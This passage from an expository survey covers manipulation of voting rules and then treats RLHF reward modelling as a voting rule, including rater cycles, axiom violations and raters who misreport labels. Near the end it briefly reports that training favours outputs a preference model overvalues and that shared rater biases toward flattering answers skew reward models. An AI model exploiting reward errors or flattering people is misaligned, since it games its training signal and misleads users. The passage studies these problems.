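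Proportionality and strategy-proofness may also be easier to combine when the candidates can be placed on a single line so that every voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. Peters's computer search found no conflict between the two properties in small elections under this restriction, but he did not identify a general rule that satisfies both.

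## Degrees of manipulability

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rank manipulable rules. For example, a rule for three members and three alternatives could pick member 1's favourite at 215 of the 216 profiles and something else at the last one. Both this rule and the Borda rule are manipulable, but the theorem does not show which gives members more reason to lie. Researchers have compared manipulable rules by how hard a useful lie is to compute, how often one exists, how much a voter must know to notice it, and how much voting power it is worth.

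### How hard a lie is to compute

In *The computational difficulty of manipulating an election* (1989), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick considered a member who knows all the other ballots and wants to elect a particular alternative x. They asked how long it takes to find a ballot that elects x, or to show that none exists.

For the Borda rule and several others, a member can use a simple method to look for a ballot that elects x. The member puts x first, then fills the remaining places from the top, each time with any alternative that would not tie or beat x if put there. If no remaining alternative meets that condition at some place, no ballot elects x. In the opening Borda example, the other two ballots give b 6 points, a 4, c 2 and d 0. The third member puts a first, which brings it to 7. In second place b would reach 8, so c goes there. In third place b would reach 7 and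 tie, so d goes there and b goes last. The resulting ballot is a, c, d, b, the same lie as in that example.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also found a rule for which the problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that the problem is also NP-hard for the single transferable vote, which is known as instant runoff when there is one winner. Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to their next choices, and repeats this until one alternative is left. Filling a ballot place by place doesn't work for this rule, because a small change can alter which alternative is eliminated first and therefore every later round, and ranking x higher can even make x lose.

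These NP-hardness results concern the hardest cases, and the difficulty grows with the number of alternatives. With four alternatives, a member has only 23 false ballots and can try them all. With ten, there are 3,628,799, which a computer can check. NP-hardness therefore gives an ordinary committee almost no protection. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) add in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* that NP-hardness does not rule out shortcuts that usually succeed, and that it only classifies rules as easy or hard to manipulate.

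### How often a lie can work

A more direct measure is the share of profiles at which some member can gain by lying. Suppose three members choose among a, b and c by plurality, and ties go to the alphabetically first alternative. A lie can help only if the members have three different favourites, which happens at 48 of the 216 profiles. Then a wins the tie. A member who favours b and ranks a last can gain by voting for c, which then wins. Likewise, a member who favours c and ranks a last can gain by voting for b. At least one of these two members ranks a last at 36 of the 48 profiles, so plurality is manipulable at 36 of the 216 profiles, or 17%.

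The same kind of count gives 51 profiles for the Borda rule, or 24%. For instant runoff it gives 24 profiles, or 11%, if a tie for elimination always removes the alphabetically last alternative.

Several theorems show that no voting rule can make such opportunities for manipulation extremely rare unless it is already close to a strategy-proof rule. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved the first in 2008, for neutral rules and three alternatives. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended it to four or more alternatives, and Mossel and Miklós Rácz later removed the assumption of neutrality.

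The theorems use a rule's distance ε from the nearest strategy-proof rule, defined as the share of profiles at which the two pick different winners. For the rule at the start of this section, ε is at most 1/216. In a random profile, with all rankings equally likely, a random member who submits a random false ballot benefits with probability at least a fixed power of ε, divided by fixed powers of the number of members and the number of alternatives. Doubling the number of members, n, therefore divides this lower bound by a constant, whereas it would square a bound such as 1/2ⁿ.

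This also weakens the case for relying on computational difficulty. If random lies succeed this often, a voter can find one that works by trial and error, even under a rule whose hardest cases are intractable.

The guarantee means little for a given committee, because its exponents are so large that the guaranteed chance is tiny. Counting profiles, as above, is more informative for small committees. Both approaches assume impartial culture, and Berker and colleagues object that any measure of frequency requires an assumption, often unrealistic, about how preferences are distributed. The count also gives the same weight to a lie that improves the result slightly as to one that prevents a disaster, and does not reflect whether the member could have known that the lie would work.

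### What a voter with little information can see

In *Obvious manipulations* (2020), Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill consider voters who understand the rule but know nothing about the other ballots. These voters can work out only which results are possible with each ballot they could cast. An obvious manipulation improves either the best or the worst of these results. This test uses no probabilities, unlike OBIC, which averages over a member's beliefs.

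Many familiar voting rules are not obviously manipulable. Suppose a committee has three or more members and its rule elects any alternative that all but one member rank first. Whatever ballot one member casts, the others can elect any alternative, so that member's best and worst possible results never change. Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, use this argument for instant runoff and for every rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The argument also covers plurality.

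The Borda rule also passes this test. As shown earlier for four alternatives, two of three members can elect any alternative by coordinating their ballots, so no ballot can improve the third member's worst case. An honest ballot can already produce that member's best case.

Obvious manipulations can appear when there are many alternatives and few voters. Under anti-plurality voting, each member votes against one alternative, and the one with the fewest votes against it wins. Suppose three members choose among five alternatives, and ties go to whichever comes first in the order d, a, b, c, e. With only three votes, at least two alternatives have none against them, and the first of these in the order wins.

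In a three-member committee, a member who ranks the alternatives a, b, c, d, e and honestly votes against e may end up with d. If the member votes against d instead, d cannot win. Neither can e, because another alternative with no votes against it always comes before e in the tie-breaking order. The worst possible result therefore improves from d to c. This obvious manipulation disappears if the committee has a fourth member. More generally, Aziz and Lam show that when each member approves k of m alternatives, approval voting with a fixed tie-breaking order is obviously manipulable only if the number of members is at most (m − 2)/(m − k).

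A rule can give every member a veto and still have no obvious manipulations. Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that a rule that uses only first choices has no obvious manipulations exactly when any alternative that a member can rule out with some ballot is also ruled out by every ballot on which that member does not rank it first. An example is the earlier rule that keeps a default unless everyone ranks the same other alternative first. Under that rule, a member rules out any alternative to the default by ranking something else first, so no special false ballot is needed.

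Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, argues that this test is too lenient for voting because the Borda rule passes it, even though many researchers consider that rule highly manipulable. Opinion polls and conversations often give voters some idea of who will win, so Ikeda considers voters who expect their worst possible result. A rule is worst-case strategy-proof if a member can never gain by lying when the other ballots would give them the worst result that honest voting can produce. This is weaker than strategy-proofness.

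No deterministic rule that represents the three-person majority committee meets this condition with three alternatives. The lie described earlier for the cyclic profile violates the condition, because the member who lies would otherwise get their last choice. Ikeda proves that with three or more alternatives, the Borda rule fails the condition for committees of any size, and plurality fails it for committees of three or more members.

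Anti-plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order passes if and only if a committee choosing among m alternatives has at least 2m − 1 members, which is five members for three alternatives. In a committee this large, the others can elect a member's last choice even if the member votes against it. The member cannot prevent this by voting against another alternative, because that would only help the last choice. In a smaller committee, the worst possible result for an honest member may be an alternative they did not vote against, and voting against that alternative instead may prevent it.

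This is a weak recommendation for anti-plurality. Suppose five members all rank a first, b second and c third, and ties go to b. If everyone votes honestly against c, a and b tie and b wins, although every member prefers a. Any one of them could elect a by voting against b instead. Worst-case strategy-proofness permits this lie because an honest vote could have elected c had the others voted differently.

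Groups have more opportunities to lie than individuals do. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) studies coalitions whose members know one another's preferences but nothing about outsiders' ballots. A joint lie is obvious if voting honestly could lead to a result that every member ranks below all the possible results of lying. It is also obvious if lying could lead to a result that every member ranks above all the possible results of voting honestly.

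Suppose *a* wins at the cyclic profile. Members 2 and 3 both prefer *c* to *a*. If they vote honestly, *a* could win, but if they both rank *c* first, *c* is certain to win, so they have an obvious manipulation. If *b* or *c* wins at the cyclic profile, another pair is in the same position. Arribillaga and colleagues extend this argument to rules that elect any alternative ranked first by more than half the members. With at least three members and three alternatives, all such rules have obvious group manipulations, except when four members choose among three alternatives, where the Borda rule has none. The cycle argument fails in that case because it needs three groups, any two of which form a majority, and four people cannot be divided this way.

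Under such rules, only a coalition of at least half the members can have an obvious manipulation, because the members outside a smaller coalition can still elect any alternative. This makes the result less alarming than it may sound, since many people would say that majority rule is working as intended when a majority agrees to replace the winner with something all its members prefer.

Some absurd rules also pass the test. Suppose three members choose between two alternatives, x and y, and y wins if an odd number of members vote for it. No coalition smaller than the whole committee can rule out either result, so no coalition has an obvious manipulation. Yet a member who wants y, and knows that exactly one colleague is voting for it, has to vote for x to make y win.

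### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Instead of lying, a voter could look for like-minded people and bring them to the vote. Berker and colleagues measure the value of a lie by how many honest copies of the voter's ballot would do at least as well. In their four-candidate example, the smallest committee that fits has 13 members:

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| The manipulator | a, b, c, d |
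| 1 other | d, a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | c, d, a, b |
| 5 | d, c, b, a |

Under the Borda rule, d, the manipulator's last choice, wins with 27 points to 26 for c, 17 for b and 8 for a. If the manipulator reports c, a, b, d instead, c rises to 28 points and wins. Adding two copies of the manipulator's honest ballot would also elect c. Each copy would give c one point and d none, so a single copy would only produce a tie.

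Instant runoff also elects d if everyone is honest. It eliminates the manipulator's favourite, a, and then c, and d beats b by 9 votes to 4. If the manipulator reports the ranking c, a, b, d instead, c has four first places and stays in. Instant runoff then eliminates a and b, in that order, and c beats d by 7 votes to 6.

Here honest copies help much less. Suppose d survives every tie for elimination and c survives none. With three or more copies, a is no longer among the weakest alternatives, so c leaves first and b second. All six of their ballots go to d, giving it 12 votes. The manipulator and the copies need 13 votes to beat d, so the lie is worth 12 honest votes.

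The manipulation leverage of a rule is the number of copies needed in the worst case. Write P + kPᵢ for the profile P with k extra copies of member i's honest ballot. The leverage for n members is the smallest number K such that, for every k ≥ K, every profile P, every member i and every false ballot Pᵢ′,

f(P + kPᵢ) = f(Pᵢ′, P₋ᵢ), or Pᵢ ranks f(P + kPᵢ) above f(Pᵢ′, P₋ᵢ).

A leverage of zero implies strategy-proofness. The definition covers every k from K upwards because extra honest votes can make the result worse for the voter. In another example, which uses instant runoff with 27 voters and five candidates, one voter can get their third choice elected by lying. Their second choice would win with 2 to 6 honest copies of their ballot, but their last choice would win with 8 to 18.

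Berker and colleagues calculate the leverage of several rules, allowing for the least favourable tie-breaking order:

| Rule | Leverage with n members and m alternatives |
|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 |
| Neutral majoritarian rules | At least n − 2 |
| Anti-plurality | Infinite |

To derive the figure for the Borda rule, suppose a member's lie replaces the winner w with x, which the member prefers. The honest ballot gives x at least one point more than w, and no ballot can put x more than m − 1 points ahead of w, so the lie closes a gap of at most m − 2 points. Each extra copy of the honest ballot closes the gap by at least one point, so m − 2 copies are always enough.

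For instant runoff, n − 1 copies are enough because the member and the copies then form a majority and can elect their favourite. The 13-member example shows that fewer copies may not be enough.

Majoritarian rules use only the winner of each pairwise vote, not its margin. The figure in the table applies to rules that pick the voter's favourite when there is only one voter. If a neutral majoritarian rule lacks this property, its leverage is infinite, unless for some committee size it declares every alternative tied at every profile.

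To see where n − 2 comes from, suppose one of seven members ranks the alternatives a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b. The majorities form a cycle. If the first member reports b, c, a, four of the seven ballots are identical and b wins. If the member instead reports honestly and up to four copies of that ballot are added, the cycle remains. A neutral majoritarian rule must then treat the three alternatives alike, and the tie-break may pick c, the member's last choice. So at least n − 2 = 5 copies are needed.

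With an odd number of members, every anonymous rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. The Borda rule avoids this bound because it does not let a bare majority elect its favourite whatever the other ballots are. An anonymous rule with low leverage in a large committee must therefore sometimes override a majority. In a small committee with many alternatives, plurality can have lower leverage than the Borda rule. With five members and ten alternatives, plurality has a leverage of 2 and the Borda rule has a leverage of 8.

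Berker and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If an anonymous rule lets every alternative win at some profile, and its leverage is at most K for committees of every size, then K is at least m − 2. No such rule can improve on Borda's guarantee. Each condition is necessary:

- Without anonymity, a dictatorship has a leverage of zero.
- If some alternatives can never win, the committee could ignore all but three of them and apply the Borda rule to those, which gives a leverage of 1.
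- If K may depend on the size of the committee, plurality has a lower leverage in the example with five members and ten alternatives.

The theorem does not cover rules whose leverage grows without limit, however slowly, as the committee grows. Whether a reasonable rule of this kind exists is an open question.

A bound that does not depend on the number of members is also useful when every member can either lie or vote honestly with k extra copies of their ballot. Under the Borda rule with k = m − 2, honesty is at least as good as lying for every member, whatever the others do. No k ensures this under plurality or instant runoff. If all three members are honest at the cyclic profile, each ranking has k + 1 ballots, and some member's last choice wins. That member can give up the copies and submit a colleague's ranking instead. That ranking then has k + 2 ballots against k + 1 for the other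 colleague's, so the member gets their second choice.

Leverage is most meaningful where voting power can grow, as when shareholders buy more shares. It is less meaningful for a hiring committee, which cannot add twelve people who agree with a current member. The measure also depends on a single worst profile, which may rarely occur, and it does not measure how much a voter would have to know to find a lie that works.

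### Rankings that disagree

The next table compares four of the rules. The first column of figures is for three members and three alternatives, with the tie-breaking described above. The other two columns are for 13 members and four alternatives.

| Rule | Manipulable profiles | Worst-case strategy-proof | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 11% | No | 12 |
| Plurality | 17% | No | 6 |
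| Borda | 24% | No | 2 |
| Anti-plurality | 26% | Yes | Infinite |

Among the first three rules, those with fewer manipulable profiles have higher leverage. The committees differ in size, but Berker and colleagues find the same disagreement between the two measures in earlier research, where several studies of frequency found the Borda rule more manipulable than its rivals. Instant runoff is also computationally harder to manipulate than Borda, while the test for obvious manipulations does not distinguish between the four rules in either committee.

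Anti-plurality is the only one of the four rules that is worst-case strategy-proof, but it has the highest figures in the other two columns. Its leverage is infinite, for example, in a committee whose five members all rank the alternatives a, b, c. One member can elect a by voting against b, but adding any number of honest voters with the same ranking would leave b the winner, because they would all vote against c.

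## Rater comparisons in AI training as a vote

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Its developers then usually train it to give answers that people prefer. They cannot write down everything that makes an answer good, so they ask raters to compare the model's outputs. When raters disagree, the training has to combine their choices into one standard, as a voting rule does. The most common method is close to the Borda rule.

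This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has four steps:

1. The model produces two outputs for the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts.
3. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives every output a single score.
4. They train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

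The third step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In this model, a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if x scores one point higher than y. The developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

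The fit merges disagreement into one score because it adds up the results of the comparisons and ignores who made them. If 60% of the labels for x and y favour x, these labels alone put x ahead by 0.41 points. The lead is the same whether 60 raters firmly prefer x and 40 firmly prefer y, or all 100 waver and each picks x six times out of ten.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that RLHF also differs from a committee vote. The number of possible outputs is unlimited, each rater compares only a few of them, and the reward model has to score outputs that no rater has seen. The voting rule inside RLHF is easiest to see without these complications.

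### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Take one prompt with a fixed list of outputs. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each output any score. Let p(x, y) be the share of raters who prefer x to y. The Bradley–Terry fit then minimises

L(r) = −Σ p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different outputs. The theorem states that if L has a minimum at finite scores, those scores rank the outputs exactly as the Borda rule does.

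To prove this, set the derivative of L with respect to r(x) to zero. This gives

Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where both sums run over the outputs y other than x. The left side is the average number of outputs that a rater ranks below x, which is x's Borda total divided by the number of raters. Now add 1/2 to both sides, which is the value of σ(r(x) − r(x)). The right side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all the outputs, including x. Since f is the same function for every output and increases with t, an output has a higher score exactly when it has more Borda points.

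*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation in this proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in a 2009 paper, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

### A majority favourite with a lower score

Suppose 100 raters honestly rank three outputs, 60 of them as x, y, z and 40 as y, z, x. A majority of 60 to 40 prefers x to each of its rivals, so x is the Condorcet winner. But y has 140 Borda points, x has 120 and z has 40. The fitted scores, of which only the differences matter, are about 0.31 for y, 0 for x and −1.24 for z.

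| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Probability in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 60% | 42% |
| x and z | 60% | 78% |
| y and z | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three percentages. The fitted scores match each output's average but not the individual comparisons, and they reverse the majority's choice between x and y.

The fourth step of RLHF can turn this small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(βr) and rescales, where β sets how strongly training favours high reward. If the original model produces each output a third of the time, the trained model will produce y 51% of the time and x 38% with β = 1, and y about 95% of the time with β = 10. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated RLHF with raters divided in the same proportions, and the trained policy produced the minority's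 favourite with probability close to one.

Choosing y may be the better outcome. If every rater values a first choice at 1, a second choice at v and a last choice at 0, then x is worth 60 in total and y is worth 40 + 60v. So y is better if v is more than 1/3, but raters who only make comparisons do not reveal v.

The influence of z, which no rater ranks first, is harder to defend. If z made up less than a fifth of the outputs in the comparisons, x would have a higher score than y. Adding three near-copies of x would make z one of six outputs, so x would overtake y even though no rater had changed their mind. This matters for language models because they often produce the same answer in many wordings. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a remedy that gives less weight to outputs that resemble many others, but developers must first decide how to measure the similarity of two texts.

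### Majority-voted labels

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The same theorem then applies to the majority results, so an output's score depends on how many pairwise contests it wins, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, x wins two contests, y wins one and z wins none, so x comes first. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model methods in general to choosing a Copeland winner, but the comparison fits only data that record just the majority's choice for each pair.

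A small panel may not reproduce the majority of all raters. Suppose developers draw new raters at random for each comparison. The majority label favours x over y with probability 0.648 for panels of three and 0.683 for panels of five. Because x overtakes y when this probability passes two-thirds, y still has the highest score with panels of three, but x has it with panels of five.

Real panels are about this size. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the public dataset MultiPref has four judgements of each comparison, and its official labels are majority votes. *ResponseRank* trains reward models on one randomly chosen judgement per comparison and tests them against the majority labels. If the raters were those in the example, a model that fitted its training data perfectly would fail this test on x and y.

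*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that seems to contradict the Borda theorem. If a single rater labels each pair, RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner, probably because the only rater for a pair is also the majority for that pair. In the example, a rater drawn at random would still choose y over x four times out of ten.

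### Cycles among raters

When majority preferences form a cycle, no scores can match all of them, because r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x) is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are the only obstacle. If there are no ties and no cycles, one output beats all the others and can be given the highest score, the output that beats all the remaining ones can be given the next highest, and so on.

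The theorem guarantees only that suitable scores exist. The 60/40 example has no cycle, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 for x, y and z would agree with every majority, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to individual choices does not produce that order.

For three outputs, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. For n outputs and at least three raters, with all rankings equally likely, they prove that the probability of a cycle is at least

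1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty as the number of outputs grows. They find the same pattern under the Luce model, in which each rater builds a ranking from the top by drawing outputs with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. Here the constants depend on the number of raters and on how unequal the weights can be.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the Luce model only weakly supports this. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers one output to another is the first output's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If the weights are unequal, the preferences of the population as a whole contain no cycle. The cycles come from asking a fixed number of raters about more and more outputs. A single cycle among a thousand outputs may also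 involve only three poor answers that the trained model would rarely give.

Measurements of cycles among real raters are scarce, partly because few datasets can reveal one. MultiPref has fewer than two comparisons per prompt on average, and a cycle needs at least three. *TASTE* (2026) measured cycles in designers' judgments of AI-generated graphic designs, with 80 cases for each of nine criteria. Random rankings would have produced cycles in 21.1% of cases. The observed rate was no higher than this for any criterion, and significantly lower for four.

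Other figures on cycles come from outside human ratings of text. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of the elections it collected, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycles within individual models' choices, at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposed a preference model that can represent cycles and tested it on artificial cyclic data, made by switching from one criterion to another, such as from honesty to helpfulness. None of this suggests that cycles are common among human raters of text, but it doesn't rule them out.

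### When the reward model overrules everyone

The Borda rule respects unanimity, since an output that every rater prefers to another gets more points. Real reward models can violate unanimity because they compute scores from features of the text, so changing one output's score also changes the scores of others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They test two axioms:

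- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers x to y, then x has a higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with every pairwise majority and a linear model can produce it, then the scores follow that ranking.

They prove that a linear model can violate both axioms if developers fit it by minimising a standard convex loss, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. In an example adapted from their construction, each output has two features. For 60% of raters, an output's value is the sum of its features. The other 40% want as little as possible of the first feature and do not care about the second.

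| Output | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | about 0.54 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | about 0.27 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

With only a, b and c, the best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of zero. Adding a near-copy of each output, including c′ for c, hardly changes the weights, because most comparisons are still between outputs like a, b and c. Every rater prefers c′ to c, but c′ gets a lower score because it has slightly less of the first feature.

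Using majority results instead of individual choices restores the second axiom but not the first, Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues show that every linear rule that depends only on pairwise majorities violates Pareto optimality in some cases. They propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the remaining output with the highest Copeland score that a linear model could place there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a linear model can represent each rater's own ranking.

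A larger model does not automatically solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that both axioms can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. The polynomial proof relies on outputs chosen after the degree is fixed, so it does not show that a given model fails on ordinary data.

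They explain that disagreement keeps the weights small, so the fit depends mostly on comparisons that are of a common kind or between very different outputs. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared outputs are equally far apart, a linear model satisfies Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, but it can still violate pairwise majority consistency. Developers could therefore protect unanimous preferences by choosing which outputs to compare, though they could only approximate even coverage.

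In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a correction to each output's linear score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it but keep the unanimous ones. The corrections do not help with outputs that the raters have not compared, so only the linear part is usable in practice. A second version of the method therefore also penalises errors in that part. On a dataset of real preferences, it produced 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The gain is modest, and the linear part is not guaranteed to satisfy either axiom.

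Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, so they apply the axioms mainly to training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. An answer that scores higher despite being worse on every principle is a more realistic danger than one that scores higher when hundreds of raters all reject it.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

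Nash learning from human feedback avoids the single score. Developers train a preference model, which estimates the probability that a rater prefers one output to another, and then look for a policy, meaning a way of choosing outputs, that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that a random rater prefers an output of π to an output of π′. For one prompt with a finite list of outputs, and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) compares the two training methods as voting rules.

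A maximal lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins for certain, so in the 60/40 example the policy always produces x. The simulation in *Jackpot!* found the same. In a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability. Suppose 40 raters rank three outputs a, b, c, 35 rank them b, c, a, and 25 rank them c, a, b:

| Output | Contest it wins | Borda points | Probability in the maximal lottery |
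|---|---|---|---|
| a | Beats b by 65 to 35 | 105 | 0.5 |
| b | Beats c by 75 to 25 | 110 | 0.2 |
| c | Beats a by 60 to 40 | 85 | 0.3 |

Each output wins exactly half the time against this lottery. For example, a beats b by 30 points and loses to c by 20, but the lottery picks b with probability 0.2 and c with probability 0.3, so the gain and loss cancel (0.2 × 30 = 0.3 × 20). A Bradley–Terry fit would give b the highest score, although 65 raters prefer a to b.

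Maximal lotteries also have an advantage when raters' utilities are unknown. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues, which assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It compares methods by the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a lower ratio is better. Let η be the sharpness of the raters' choices, where a larger η means fewer errors. For large η, the ratio can reach about η for RLHF without a penalty, but only about η/2 for maximal lotteries. Apart from small terms, no method that uses a single comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio below η/2.

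These benefits come with drawbacks. In a cycle, two users with the same question may get different answers, which is reasonable for a poem but awkward for medical advice. Without a cycle, a 51% majority can determine every answer, and the minority has no more influence than under a Copeland rule. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but this works only when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle among three outputs does not guarantee that, because a fourth output may beat all three.

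Practical versions only approximate a maximal lottery, because there are too many possible outputs to calculate it exactly. Instead, the model trains against versions of itself. Developers also add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) observes that this penalty can change which axioms the method satisfies, and that the guarantees depend on its form. Adding exact copies of an output to a maximal lottery does not affect the other outputs' chances, but adding near-copies can, however similar they are.

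The preference model can also be wrong about outputs unlike those in its training data. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that training tends to produce outputs that trigger such errors, because it favours outputs that the preference model overvalues. Replacing a reward model with a preference model does not remove this problem.

### When disagreement is noise

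Everything so far treats the raters as voters who want different things. RLHF has a better justification if they share a standard but sometimes make mistakes in applying it, like the members of a jury. Each output then has a true score, and combining many judgements is a sensible way to estimate it. If the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The output with the highest true score is the Condorcet winner and has the most Borda points, so RLHF and Nash learning both favour it.

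Raters make errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical rater in two datasets often gave inconsistent scores on similar prompts. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, the language model GPT-3.5 relabelled comparisons using the same objective as the original raters and agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as researchers had agreed with raters in an earlier study. Two judges with the same values would agree at this rate if each were right 75.5% of the time and their errors were independent.

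*TASTE* also favours this explanation. It argues that opposed factions would raise the rate of cycles above the random level, so it attributes the low rates to a weak shared order and individual noise. Not all opposed factions would do this, however. The two groups in the 60/40 example are sharply opposed, but any odd-sized panel drawn from them has a majority with identical rankings, so it can never produce a cycle.

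A better test compares the sizes of the majorities. In the 60/40 example, everyone prefers y to z. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, z would score far below y, and since 60% prefer x to y, nearly everyone would prefer x to z, but 40% do not. Noise around a common score cannot explain this pattern. Developers can also ask the same raters again, because noise changes a rater's answers from one occasion to the next, while a difference in values persists. With only one comparison from each rater, developers cannot tell an indifferent population from an evenly split one. Halpern and colleagues cite results in which two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of opinions, under some conditions on the raters' preferences.

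Disagreement among raters is most plausibly noise where an answer can be checked, such as a calculation or a short program, and where raters who look again tend to converge. It is least plausibly noise on questions of politics, taste or acceptable risk. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tries to isolate real disagreement by excluding comparisons in which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Developers could apply a different rule to the remaining comparisons.

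Even raters with a common standard can skew a reward model if their errors have a common cause, such as the liking for long or flattering answers that Dai and Fleisig mention. More comparisons average out independent mistakes, but they only increase the model's statistical confidence in a bias that the raters share.

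## Raters who misreport to steer a model

In the 60/40 example, where 60 raters rank the outputs x, y, z and 40 rank them y, z, x, RLHF puts y ahead of x by 140 Borda points to 120. If 21 of the 60 lie and answer as if their ranking were x, z, y, then y falls to 119 points and x has the highest score.

These 21 raters have to lie only when they compare y with z, where they choose z although all 100 raters prefer y. The 40 raters who favour y cannot counter this by lying, because their honest answers already put y first and x last. Adding 21 honest raters with the ranking x, y, z would also put x one point ahead, by 162 to 161, so each lie has the same effect as one extra honest vote. With three outputs, no lie can have a larger effect under the Borda rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that the link between RLHF and the Borda rule can give raters a reason to misreport.

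Whether the liars gain depends on the parameter β, which measures how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 1, the lie raises the share of x among the model's outputs from 38% to 41%, but it also lowers the share of y from 51% to 41% and raises that of z from 11% to 18%. If the liars value x at 1, y at v and z at 0, they gain only if v is below about 1/3. With β = 10, the share of x rises from about 5% to just over half and z remains negligible, so the liars gain for almost any v below 1.

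### How much one rater can change

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters who each label n pairs of outputs. Every output has d known features, and a rater's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rater's true weights, while a strategic rater answers as if the weights were different. A training method is strategy-proof if no rater can raise their expected reward from the trained model by using false weights, whatever labels the others supply. The developers want to maximize the raters' average reward, which the paper calls social welfare.

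Two existing methods fail this test. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each rater's weights and maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' combined reward. Suppose it has enough data to estimate the weights exactly. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Output | Features | Reward to rater 1 | Reward to rater 2 | Total | Total if rater 1 reports (1, −1) |
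|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

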